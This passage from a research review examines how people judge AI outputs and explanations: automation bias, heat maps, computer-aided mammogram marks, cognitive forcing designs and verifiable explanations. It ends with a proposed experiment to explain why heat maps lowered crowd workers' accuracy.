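Thirty online participants per group judged whether the model's answers were right. They saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the picture. On one set of questions, adding the combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone. The share of wrong answers that people believed fell by 15.4 points, and the share of right answers that they doubted fell by 5.3. Unlike the boxes on the birds, the score improved both kinds of judgement, so it helped people tell wrong answers from right ones.

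These results leave out people who said they were unsure. Every group saw an explanation, so the results show the benefit of adding a score but not whether written reasons help. People did about as well when the score was labelled simply as the AI's confidence. The benefit came from a separate check of the explanation against the image, which a sighted person could partly do by looking.

People who can see the image may still fail to overrule an AI's wrong verdict. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) asked people to accept or reject a computer's alignment of two-dimensional and three-dimensional medical images, with help from an AI's verdict. They usually did well when the AI was right but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong, with or without explanations. Weighted to reflect how often the AI errs, their accuracy was 68% with the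 AI and explanations and 55% when they worked alone. They also trusted the AI more when it came with explanations.

Some recent studies set an easier standard by comparing people's performance with random guessing. *EPIC* (2025), which explains a label with typical parts of training pictures, measured responses to right and wrong predictions separately. Participants recognised correct predictions on everyday objects and birds significantly more often than chance. The earlier experiments show that people also do this without an explanation, so the result does not establish that the explanation helped.

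### The experiments side by side

The table shows changes in percentage points. A plus sign means that people accepted more right labels or rejected more wrong ones. Unless otherwise noted, the changes are relative to people who saw only the label and confidence score.

| Study | Task | Map or other display | Accepting right labels | Rejecting wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen | Check labels of everyday objects | Grad-CAM | +3.5 | −1.4 |
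| | | ExtremalPerturb | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| | | Three similar pictures | +3.7 | +2.5 |
| | Check dog breeds | Grad-CAM | +2.7 | −2.2 |
| | | ExtremalPerturb | +3.9 | −9.2 |
| | | Three similar pictures | +4.4 | −8.7 |
| | Experts check everyday objects | Grad-CAM or similar pictures | Not reported | 70% and 73% on adversarial images; no group without explanations |
| Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen | Check labels of everyday objects | Matched parts in boxes | +2.7 | −11.4 |
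| | Check bird species | Matched parts in boxes | −3.9 | +12.2 |
| | Check bird species, compared with the same display without boxes | Matched parts in boxes | −6.7 | +14.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Judge predictions with hidden names | Grad-CAM and three others | No group without explanations | No group without explanations |
| Im and colleagues | Choose the better classifier; predict the effect of blur | Oracle, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM | Not measured | Not measured |
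| He, Srinivasan and colleagues | Judge answers about an unseen image, compared with a written explanation alone | Written explanation with combined score | +5.3 | +15.4 |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Solve visual problems with an AI's answer | Written reasons, highlights or probabilities | No significant difference in overall accuracy | Probabilities did best |
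| *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* | Accept or reject an image alignment | AI verdict, with or without explanations | People usually did well | People often missed errors in both cases |

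## Training and display changes meant to help people catch errors

If people accept wrong advice because they don't check it, training or display changes that get them to check should help them catch more errors. Trying these changes therefore also tests whether a lack of checking is the cause. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because people may have ignored the change, or they may have checked and still missed the error.

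### A partner, a prompt and a lesson about the bias

Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, using the same flight task and imperfect aid as in the 80-student experiment. Forty-eight students worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch for events and did multiplication problems. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

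During training, some crews learned that they could check directives against the gauges and map, while others learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, but first learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, of 6 | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 | 36% |
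| Told they must check | 3.31 | 45% |
| Told they must check, and taught about the errors | 2.59 | 57% |

The partner, the prompt and the plain instruction to check made no significant difference. Skitka reports that the lesson about the bias worked better than the other two kinds of training. Its advantage over the weakest training is fairly clear. But if each group had 32 crews, then based on the published averages and spreads, chance alone would produce a gap like the one between the lesson and the instruction (the last two rows) about one time in seven, so the lesson may have added little to the instruction.

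None of the remedies reduced omission errors, and crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. The prompt was unlikely to help because it appeared only when the aid gave a directive, but the lesson had covered omission errors too. In the Berlin experiments, however, students who had experienced missed faults in training became better at noticing the next one, so people may learn more from experiencing such a failure than from hearing about it.

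Skitka did not record what the students looked at. The "Verify" prompt may have failed because students stopped noticing it or glanced at the gauges without taking in the readings.

### Searching a mammogram before the marks appear

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested a change in the order of events. Kunar pasted cancers onto healthy mammograms and trained people with no experience of reading mammograms to find them. One image in ten contained a cancer. Simulated software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20% and left the other 20% unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

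Twenty people judged 1,000 images with the marks visible from the start. In another session, they judged each image without marks, then saw any marks and could change their answer. They missed 21% of the cancers when they searched first and 29% when they saw the marks immediately. False alarms did not differ significantly.

The improvement came from cancers where the software had marked the wrong place. This suggests that an early mark keeps people from searching the rest of the image. When the software marked nothing, the order made no significant difference. When the mark was correct, people who had searched first missed more cancers (11% versus 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon an answer they had already given. This loss matters more when the software is more accurate.

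People who searched first also saw every image twice, which could have helped by itself. Kunar doubts that they searched thoroughly the second time, because they took only about half a second, compared with one and a quarter seconds the first time. Testing a group that saw the marks both times would have shown whether the second look alone helped.

The US Food and Drug Administration already requires readers to examine a mammogram before they see the marks. But the British readers who missed so many unmarked cancers had also been told to look at the films before the printout. Kunar's participants had to commit to an answer first, which is harder to skip than looking.

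In a separate experiment, Kunar let people decide after their first answer whether to see the marks. Participants asked for the marks on only 34% of images, and were not significantly more likely to ask when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but made fewer false alarms (17% instead of 30%). The neurosurgeons who could choose whether to see a heat map also declined it for most scans, and an optional aid can't correct many mistakes if people rarely ask for it.

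### Mild and strong warnings

In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested warnings using similar images. In each of three experiments, 40 people read about either the benefits or the dangers of the marks.

The mild warning, that the marks were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly, had no detectable effect. People given the stronger warning were told that the marks were often wrong, that others had relied on them instead of searching properly, and that they should ignore the marks. Compared with people told to use the marks, they missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms over marks on healthy tissue.

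Half the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When Kunar and Watson repeated it with cancer in one image in ten, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but not misses. Cancer is rarer still in real screening, so such a warning may do little to prevent misses, the more dangerous kind of error.

The strong warning combined information with an order, so it is unclear which of them worked. The comparison group had also been urged to use the marks, and no group received neutral instructions, so some of the difference could come from that encouragement making people worse.

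Even people told to ignore the marks found more cancers when the marks were correct, so they had apparently not managed to ignore them. This suggests that people don't rely on machines only to save effort, because a bright red box can draw the eye of someone who has decided to search without it.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs they call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a person's automatic acceptance of advice. In the study, 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour.

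A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates on the plate and suggested replacing something else. Some workers immediately saw its suggestion, the ingredients it had recognised and the estimated benefits of each replacement. With the forcing designs, workers had to answer before they saw this information, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to get it.

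| Workers who picked the right ingredient | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, showing its suggestion immediately lowered workers' performance by 41 percentage points, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points. Too little independent thought therefore seems to explain part of the harm, but more than half of the loss remained even with the forcing designs.

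The workers who had to answer first are the most informative group. On the questions the AI got wrong, they were presumably right about half the time at first, like the workers without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so these workers probably scored near 27% in the end. If so, many of them gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. The neurosurgeons did the same with some of their diagnoses, although they too had answered before seeing the prediction. Making people answer first does not prevent them from discounting their own judgement in favour of the machine's answer.

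Forcing also seems to have made workers less accurate when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without it, so the averages imply that workers were right in about 67% of these cases, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Workers also tended to do worse on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system more, so a company that chose a design by user preference could easily choose the wrong one.

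On the full task, which required choosing both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success rate from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance.

The designs do not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 373 people, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about violence risk in psychiatry. One possible reason is that extra thought helps when the answer is visible on a plate, but studying a patient's details cannot show whether that person will become violent.

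### Making the answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

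In five studies, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted its path through the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path did not measurably change how often people followed the AI's wrong suggestions. In the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people followed them less often when the path was highlighted. A written version of the path ("left, left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, although it contained the same information. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it never followed a wrong suggestion. But the group was small, and the blue line was close to a plain warning that the AI had made a mistake.

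People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. With an AI that is wrong one time in five, perfect checking would earn about ten cents more per maze than always accepting its suggestions at the higher rate, and a fifth of a cent more at the lower. The larger bonus gave people no new information, so this is good evidence that they sometimes skip checks they could have made.

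The same reasoning helps explain the results on image labels. Anyone can check the label "teapot" at a glance, so a heat map saves almost no effort. Checking a dog breed is hard, but a heat map that highlights the dog's face doesn't help someone who doesn't know what that breed's face looks like.

### What a viewer can verify from a heat map

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes the machine's reasoning. They compare a highlighted maze path to the solution of a hard mathematical puzzle, which may take a very long time to find but only a moment to confirm.

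They count a result as a success if a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Of the 29 results they tabulate from earlier studies, they judge that only five involved explanations that allowed verification, and all five met this standard. Among the other 24 results, 21 fell short. The remaining three met the standard, but the person and AI also met it when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

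Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations were verifiable. The five successes involved mazes and questions answered from text, not photographs. Fok and Weld's standard is also based on overall performance, so it can miss a change in how many errors people catch.

In one example, a program diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan, and its heat map highlights an artefact outside the lung. A viewer who knows anatomy can verify that the highlighted spot is not lung tissue, so it is poor evidence for the diagnosis. But the viewer can't conclude that the patient is healthy, because the program may be right for a bad reason. The map saves the viewer no work, because they still have to read the scan from the beginning.

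If the map instead highlights a lump inside the lung, the viewer can confirm that the lump is there, but the colour does not show whether the lump is cancerous or whether the program missed something elsewhere. This map looks much more reassuring than the other one, but the viewer still has to make the diagnosis.

A heat map is most useful for showing that a model based its label on the wrong part of an image, but someone still has to recognise the mistake. Clinicians who saw bones highlighted as the explanation for a pneumonia score had this kind of clue, and their accuracy hardly improved.

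Another of Fok and Weld's examples is closer to the problem with labels. To check which of three exits has the shortest route, a person needs to see the paths to all three. A label also comes from a comparison, since the classifier chooses the highest-scoring name. But even with maps for four bird species, crowd workers did little better than chance at finding the correct one when the classifier was wrong. A person can measure a path, but judging a patch of colour on a wing requires knowing what each species looks like. Similar pictures can supply some of that knowledge, as they did for the bee-eater labelled "lorikeet".

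### Checking figures that an AI has extracted

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how several factors affected the way 2,784 people checked for errors. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Each participant checked ten tables. The results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

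How many errors people caught depended heavily on what they had to do to see them:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but participants had to understand them and apply them to the table. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, and about as long whether or not they judged correctly, so haste is a poor explanation for most of the missed errors. Reminding someone to check won't help much if they look at the right cell and don't realise that it breaks a rule.

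Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This led them to reject fewer figures and let more errors through. The published version of *Bias in the Loop* emphasises this harm in its abstract. But these participants also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems mainly to have made people more willing to accept figures, whether correct or not. A label-checking tool that requires a replacement for every rejected label could have the same effect.

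A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. This is consistent with the maze result, because a small prize that most people will not win is a much weaker incentive than payment for every correct answer. The bonus also could not help people who did not understand the rules.

It also made no meaningful difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. In the Berlin experiment, students who had seen an early failure seemed to do better later. But people in this study may have missed some of the early errors, and the errors they missed couldn't have made them more careful.

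Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how well they understand tables. Employers who pick sceptical checkers might catch more errors, but this experiment does not show that making existing staff more sceptical would help them catch more.

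## Whether automation bias explains the crowd workers' drop in accuracy

Warnings, forced delays and lessons about automation bias apply when a person sees a machine's answer and must decide whether to accept it. Shen and Huang's crowd workers never faced that decision, because their task was to guess a hidden label that they knew was wrong.

| Case | Did people see a machine's answer? | Could it be wrong without their knowing? | What could contradict it? | What counted as an error? |
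|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the flight task | Yes, except when the aid missed an event | Yes | Gauges and a map that were always right | Following a wrong directive or missing an event |
| Pilots with a false fire message | Yes | Yes | Other engine instruments | Shutting down a healthy engine |
| Mammogram readers with marks | Marked places, but no conclusion | Yes | The films, though some cancers were nearly invisible | Failing to recall a woman with cancer, or recalling a healthy one |
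| Radiologists with suggested ratings | Yes | Yes | The mammogram | Giving the wrong category |
| People checking a displayed label | Yes | Yes | The photograph, if they knew the object | Accepting a wrong label or rejecting a right one |
| Crowd workers guessing a wrong label | No | No, they knew it was wrong | Nothing, because they saw no answer | Picking an option the classifier had not chosen |

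The most important difference, shown in the last column, is that crowd workers went wrong by failing to agree with the machine, whereas people in the other cases can go wrong by agreeing with it. A worker who could somehow tell what the classifier had answered, and always deferred to it, would have scored 100%.

### The strict reading

In the strict sense, automation bias means using a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The crowd workers had no label to rely on, so they could not make a commission error, and neither could Skitka's students who worked without an aid.

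An omission error would require a problem that the machine didn't flag. The only problem here was the wrong label, and workers were told about it in the instructions every time.

Some accounts of automation bias also require contrary evidence. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that a pilot who follows a navigation instruction may show automation bias if the instruments show visible discrepancies, but not if there is no contrary evidence. They call the bias weak when people don't consult the contrary evidence and strong when they know about it and follow the machine anyway. Neither form fits the crowd workers, because a heat map marks where the classifier's evidence lay, and nothing in a photograph of a violin can contradict that.

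The usual measures of automation bias don't fit either. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total. The most common measure was agreement with incorrect recommendations. Others included how often people changed their answers to match the AI's and estimates of how much weight they gave its advice. These measures can't be used for people who received no recommendation.

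### The heat map as a machine cue

One could reply that the map itself is the machine output, and some descriptions of automation bias allow this reading. Manzey and colleagues quote one from the 1999 article on the student experiment, in which commission errors can come from "discounting other sources of information in the presence of computer-generated cues". A heat map is such a cue, and workers may have relied on it instead of studying the picture.

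The mammogram marks are the best evidence for this broader interpretation because they show that a display can do harm without containing an answer. The marks gave readers no conclusion about any patient, yet readers found fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked.

Such cues can affect both where people look and what they conclude. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) studies how cues lead people to stop searching too soon, and notes that people don't clearly remember where they have already looked. Kunar and Watson distinguish searching for a mass on a mammogram from deciding what it is. In one of their experiments, people who found a cancer were more likely to mistake it for a harmless mass when the software had marked the wrong place. The same laboratory has seen this effect in only some of its experiments.

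The study closest to this question in Romeo and Conti's review is by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, who gave 92 radiologists mammograms with AI suggestions and explanations such as heat maps. The maps improved accuracy only when the suggestions were correct, and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when the suggestions were wrong. Romeo and Conti think the radiologists probably used the maps as a shortcut, focusing on the highlighted areas and neglecting the rest. But they also report no significant overall difference between the groups, and these radiologists had a suggestion to follow as well as a map.

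The review is also limited as a guide to heat maps because it excluded conference papers and preprints, which made up about 70% of the publications Müller found on heat maps and human performance.

On the broader reading of automation bias, a crowd worker earning five cents a picture might look at the bright patches, think of something that goes with them, and pick an option without considering the whole photograph. The instructions may have encouraged this. Shen and Huang described the maps as "visualizations that try to show how the algorithm sees this image". For one map, they told workers that the algorithm had been allowed to see only 20% of the picture and had chosen which 20% mattered most. A worker who took this literally had good reason to ignore the other 80%.

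Stopping the search early explains little of the workers' drop in accuracy, because they had little to search for. A reader who stops early can miss a cancer, which may be a faint shape anywhere on a large film, but a violin fills much of a photograph. The workers also had its correct name in writing and the five options on the screen. A map could still have changed what they concluded from a picture they had seen clearly.

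A more serious objection is that the crowd workers were answering a different kind of question from mammogram readers. A mammogram reader's question is about the breast, so relying on a mark can mean neglecting better evidence. The crowd workers' question was about the classifier, and the maps were their only information about how it had treated that picture, so the task invited them to use the maps. Doing so would be a mistake only if they gave the maps too much weight, which is an error in weighing evidence rather than a failure to look for it.

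Highlights can also redirect people's attention without making them defer to the software. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, list automation bias and misdirected attention as separate reasons why explanations fail. They asked 30 people whether medical articles belonged to topics that software had predicted. In one condition, participants saw the software's confidence and could highlight the sentences that had influenced it most. Sixteen said the highlighting affected how they read, and some read only the highlighted sentences. But participants agreed with the software about 58% of the time in both conditions. Their accuracy was 63% with the extra information and 60% without it, not a significant difference. They took about 15 seconds longer per article when they had the extra information.

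The broader reading therefore remains possible, but only if "automation bias" means almost any harmful effect of a machine's display. It also doesn't explain why the maps lowered scores on look-alike and background errors while scores on two other kinds rose slightly, a pattern any good explanation has to account for.

### Poor maps, too many maps and different workers

Inaccurate or uninformative maps could lower scores only if workers acted on them. Müller describes a quality-inspection experiment in which people shown misplaced highlights did worse than people shown none, so bad maps can do harm when a task depends on knowing where to look. If that happened here, misplaced highlights should have done the most harm when the wrong label named a second object in the picture, because workers had to find that object. Workers did slightly better on those pictures, but the second experiment included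 only 20 of them, so this is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

Even accurate maps may have been uninformative because they show only locations. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, gave people a different kind of information, the pictures most similar to the one in question according to the classifier's internal features. This made people better at predicting whether the classifier would label a picture correctly. Their task was easier than naming a particular wrong label, but the result fits the view that people need to know what the classifier found in a picture as well as where.

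Five maps with five descriptions may also have been too much to take in. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, cites evidence that more explanation can increase mental effort or over-reliance. Müller found studies in which heat maps slowed people down or overloaded them, but also found that several maps of one picture worked better than one, at least when researchers had designed the maps to complement each other. Shen and Huang's five maps came from unrelated methods and could easily disagree.

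The results of the second experiment don't fit overload, which should lower scores on every kind of error, and probably most on the hardest. Workers without maps found look-alike errors the easiest to guess, but these were among the errors on which maps lowered scores most. The hardest were errors based on part of the object, and workers scored 5 points higher on these with maps. On those pictures and the ones with a second object combined, workers scored about 4 points higher with maps, with a margin of error from −3 to 12 if every guess is independent, which makes a uniform loss of 10 points unlikely. The real margin is probably somewhat wider, because each worker made many guesses.

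The drop might also reflect differences between the groups of workers. Carelessness is a poor explanation, again because careless people should do worse on everything. Differences in vocabulary explain the pattern better. ImageNet's names include many animals and plants that few people know, and someone who doesn't know that a lorikeet is a bird can't see that the name suits a photograph of a bee-eater. A group with more such people would lose the most accuracy on look-alike errors. However, most workers in the first experiment guessed both with and without maps, and the same pattern appeared there. Vocabulary could therefore explain part of the second experiment's result, but it can hardly explain both results.

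### Reading the map as a picture of an object

People may misunderstand what a highlight means. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that people easily divide an image into meaningful parts, while a classifier does not base its decision on such parts. A worker who sees colour over a violin may think the classifier recognised a violin, when it only responded to some pattern of edges and texture there.

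In label checking, this misunderstanding could be dangerous, because a map that covers the right object makes the label look well founded. It explains the crowd result less well, because the correct name was never among the options. A worker who thought the algorithm had recognised the violin could not choose "violin" and would naturally choose the option most like it, which was usually the right answer. The misunderstanding would lower scores only if it led workers to match the options to the highlighted part instead of the whole picture.

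### Losing a strategy that worked

With random alternatives, workers could usually succeed just by choosing the label closest to what the image showed, and a map may have led them away from this approach. Suppose the classifier labels a ladybird "leaf beetle", and the options are leaf beetle, pizza, trombone, castle and sock. Leaf beetle is the obvious choice. But if a map hides everything except the ladybird's round red back and dark spots, the worker may wonder how an algorithm would label a red disc with dark spots, and choose pizza.

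In Yang and colleagues' barn and weathervane experiment, maps seemed to make people less likely to assume that a classifier would label an image as they would. That helps when the classifier errs on an easy picture. But in Shen and Huang's task, workers' best guide was their own sense of which things look alike, so they became less accurate when the maps led them to doubt it.

Some evidence also suggests that information about a classifier can change how people see the picture itself. Glasgow and colleagues found signs that the similar pictures influenced their participants' own classifications. A map might do the same by making a ladybird's spots more noticeable than its overall shape.

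A theory of how people interpret heat maps shows how large the effect could be. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start with the label they would expect from the picture alone. They then compare the map with the region that they themselves would have marked to justify each label:

P(label | map, picture) ∝ P(label | picture) × exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

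The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the person's expectation before seeing the map. Similarity runs from 0, when the map and the person's own region don't overlap, to 1, when they match exactly. The number λ determines how strongly a mismatch counts against a label.

To test the theory, the researchers had people predict which of two labels a classifier had given to each of 89 pictures. Other participants outlined the regions they thought mattered for each label. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86). However, one of the two labels was always the correct name for the picture, so the theory remains untested on a task like Shen and Huang's.

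In the ladybird example, suppose that 84% of workers without a map choose leaf beetle and 4% choose each of the other labels. The map covers only a quarter of the area people would outline for leaf beetle, which gives a similarity of 0.5. It closely matches the area they would outline for pizza (0.9) and barely overlaps the areas for the other labels (0.1). With λ set at 5, the share choosing leaf beetle falls to about 73%, and the share choosing pizza rises to 26%.

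These invented workers weigh the map against the picture, so they show no automation bias in the strict sense. If they had set aside their own view and gone by the map alone, only about 11% would have chosen leaf beetle. But average scores can't easily distinguish weighing the map from relying on it alone. The accuracy of Shen and Huang's workers fell from 84% to 66% on look-alike errors. If every map were as misleading as the ladybird's, workers who relied on the map alone in a quarter of guesses would show the same fall.

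### Why maps hurt on background errors

Workers may not have needed the maps on background errors, where maps should have been most useful. Someone looking at a bathroom can ask which of the five options belongs in one, and "shower curtain" will usually be the only candidate, so the worker doesn't need to know that the classifier used the room.

With a map, the same worker may see colour on the tiles or the bath and look for an option that resembles them. No highlighted part will look like the answer, because the photograph contains no curtain. The whole scene would have suggested the answer, but the map splits it into parts. In an experiment that Müller reviews, people who saw only the highlighted parts of pictures could easily name the category when it depended on a single object, but found it harder when it depended on the whole scene or on how objects related to each other.

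The habit of matching options to the highlighted part would also explain the small gains. If the classifier has labelled a second object in the picture, the highlighted part is the answer. If it has mistaken a restaurant's dome for a rickshaw's canopy, looking at the dome helps. The habit does harm when the answer depends on an object's overall look or the scene around it.

The explanation that best fits the category results is therefore that workers lost a good strategy. But it is easy to find an explanation that fits four changes in accuracy after seeing them, and two of the four could be chance. Workers would also have produced these results if they had stopped studying the photograph and relied on the map alone, as in the broader reading of automation bias. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence about what workers did before they answered.

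A simple first test would be to look at which wrong options Shen and Huang's workers chose. If the maps drew people towards options that resembled the highlighted part, the extra mistakes on each picture should cluster on one option, such as pizza. The extra mistakes should be spread more evenly across all four wrong options if the maps only confused or tired people.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

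A new experiment could use one set of mislabelled photographs for two tasks. In the hidden-label task, workers would see the photograph and its correct name and guess the classifier's wrong label, as before. In the shown-label task, they would see the photograph with the classifier's label and choose the name they thought was correct. The options in both tasks would include the classifier's label, but only those in the shown-label task would include the correct name. The shown-label task would also need many correctly labelled photographs, so that workers could not assume every label was wrong.

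Within each task, the researchers would randomly assign workers to see a real map, a shuffled map or no map. A shuffled map comes from a different photograph, so it looks like an explanation but contains no information about the photograph the worker is judging. It should cover about as much of the main object as the real map does, because workers might dismiss a patch of colour on empty sky.

The remaining options would be either random or look-alikes. For the ladybird, look-alikes might be other small round insects. If the look-alikes were too similar, workers without maps would be close to guessing, so no map could lower their scores much. The researchers should therefore test the options beforehand and choose a set on which workers without maps are right about half the time.

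Participants answer a different question in each task, so raw scores should not be compared between tasks. It is more useful to measure how much the maps change performance within each task. The shown-label task also needs a group that sees neither label nor map, to measure how often people would choose the classifier's wrong label on their own.

| Explanation | Shown label | Hidden label, random options | Hidden label, look-alike options | Gaze and time |
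|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict automation bias | People accept wrong labels after little checking, perhaps more often with a map | Maps make no difference | Maps make no difference | Little time on the photograph when a label is present |
| The map replaces study of the picture | More wrong labels accepted with either map | Lower scores with either map | Lower scores with either map | Less time on the photograph, and less of it viewed |
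| Inaccurate or uninformative maps | Real maps no better than shuffled ones | Real maps no better than shuffled ones | Real maps no better than shuffled ones | No clear prediction |
| Too much to take in | Slower and less accurate with either map | Lower scores on every kind of error | Lower scores on every kind of error | More time in total, much of it on the maps |
| The map seems to show the true object | More wrong labels accepted when the map covers the object | Little change | Little change | Long looks at the highlighted object |
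| Differences between workers | No effect of maps after random assignment | No effect of maps after random assignment | No effect of maps after random assignment | No difference between groups |
| Losing a good strategy | Little change on familiar objects | Lower scores, mostly from choosing options that resemble the highlighted part | Smaller loss, or a gain if real maps are informative | Normal time on the photograph |

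Comparing the two hidden-label columns lets us distinguish the loss of a good strategy from most other explanations for the drop in accuracy. Resemblance is a weaker guide when several options look like the object, so a map that draws people away from relying on it lowers their accuracy less. Someone who has stopped looking at the photograph should lose accuracy with both kinds of options.

Tracking workers' gaze would provide a second test of the same point. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, lists measures that would suit this experiment: how soon a person first looks at the target, how long they look at it, how far their eyes travel in total, and how much of the image they cover. Accurate eye tracking usually needs a laboratory. Online, the researchers could instead keep the photograph, the map and the options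 covered until a worker clicked on each, as the Berlin group did with its gauges. Neither method would show whether workers took in what they looked at, a limit familiar from the Berlin work.

Another group could guess first and then see the map, the order that worked best when Kunar tested marks on mammograms. The researchers could then count how many people switched from the right answer to a wrong one and check whether the new answer resembled the highlighted part. A separate group could guess twice without a map, to measure how often people change their minds anyway. Some researchers worry that people search less thoroughly at first if they know help is coming, although Kunar's results suggested otherwise.

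The main design would use only one map, so another group should see all five of the original maps. If accuracy drops with five maps but not with one, overload or disagreement between the maps becomes a much more plausible explanation.

The experiment would have to be far larger than Shen and Huang's. Suppose maps lower scores by ten points when the options are random and not at all when they are look-alikes. If each worker judged 20 photographs and workers differed moderately in ability, the researchers would need about 66 workers in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The 12 main conditions would then require about 800 people, compared with 150 in the original study.
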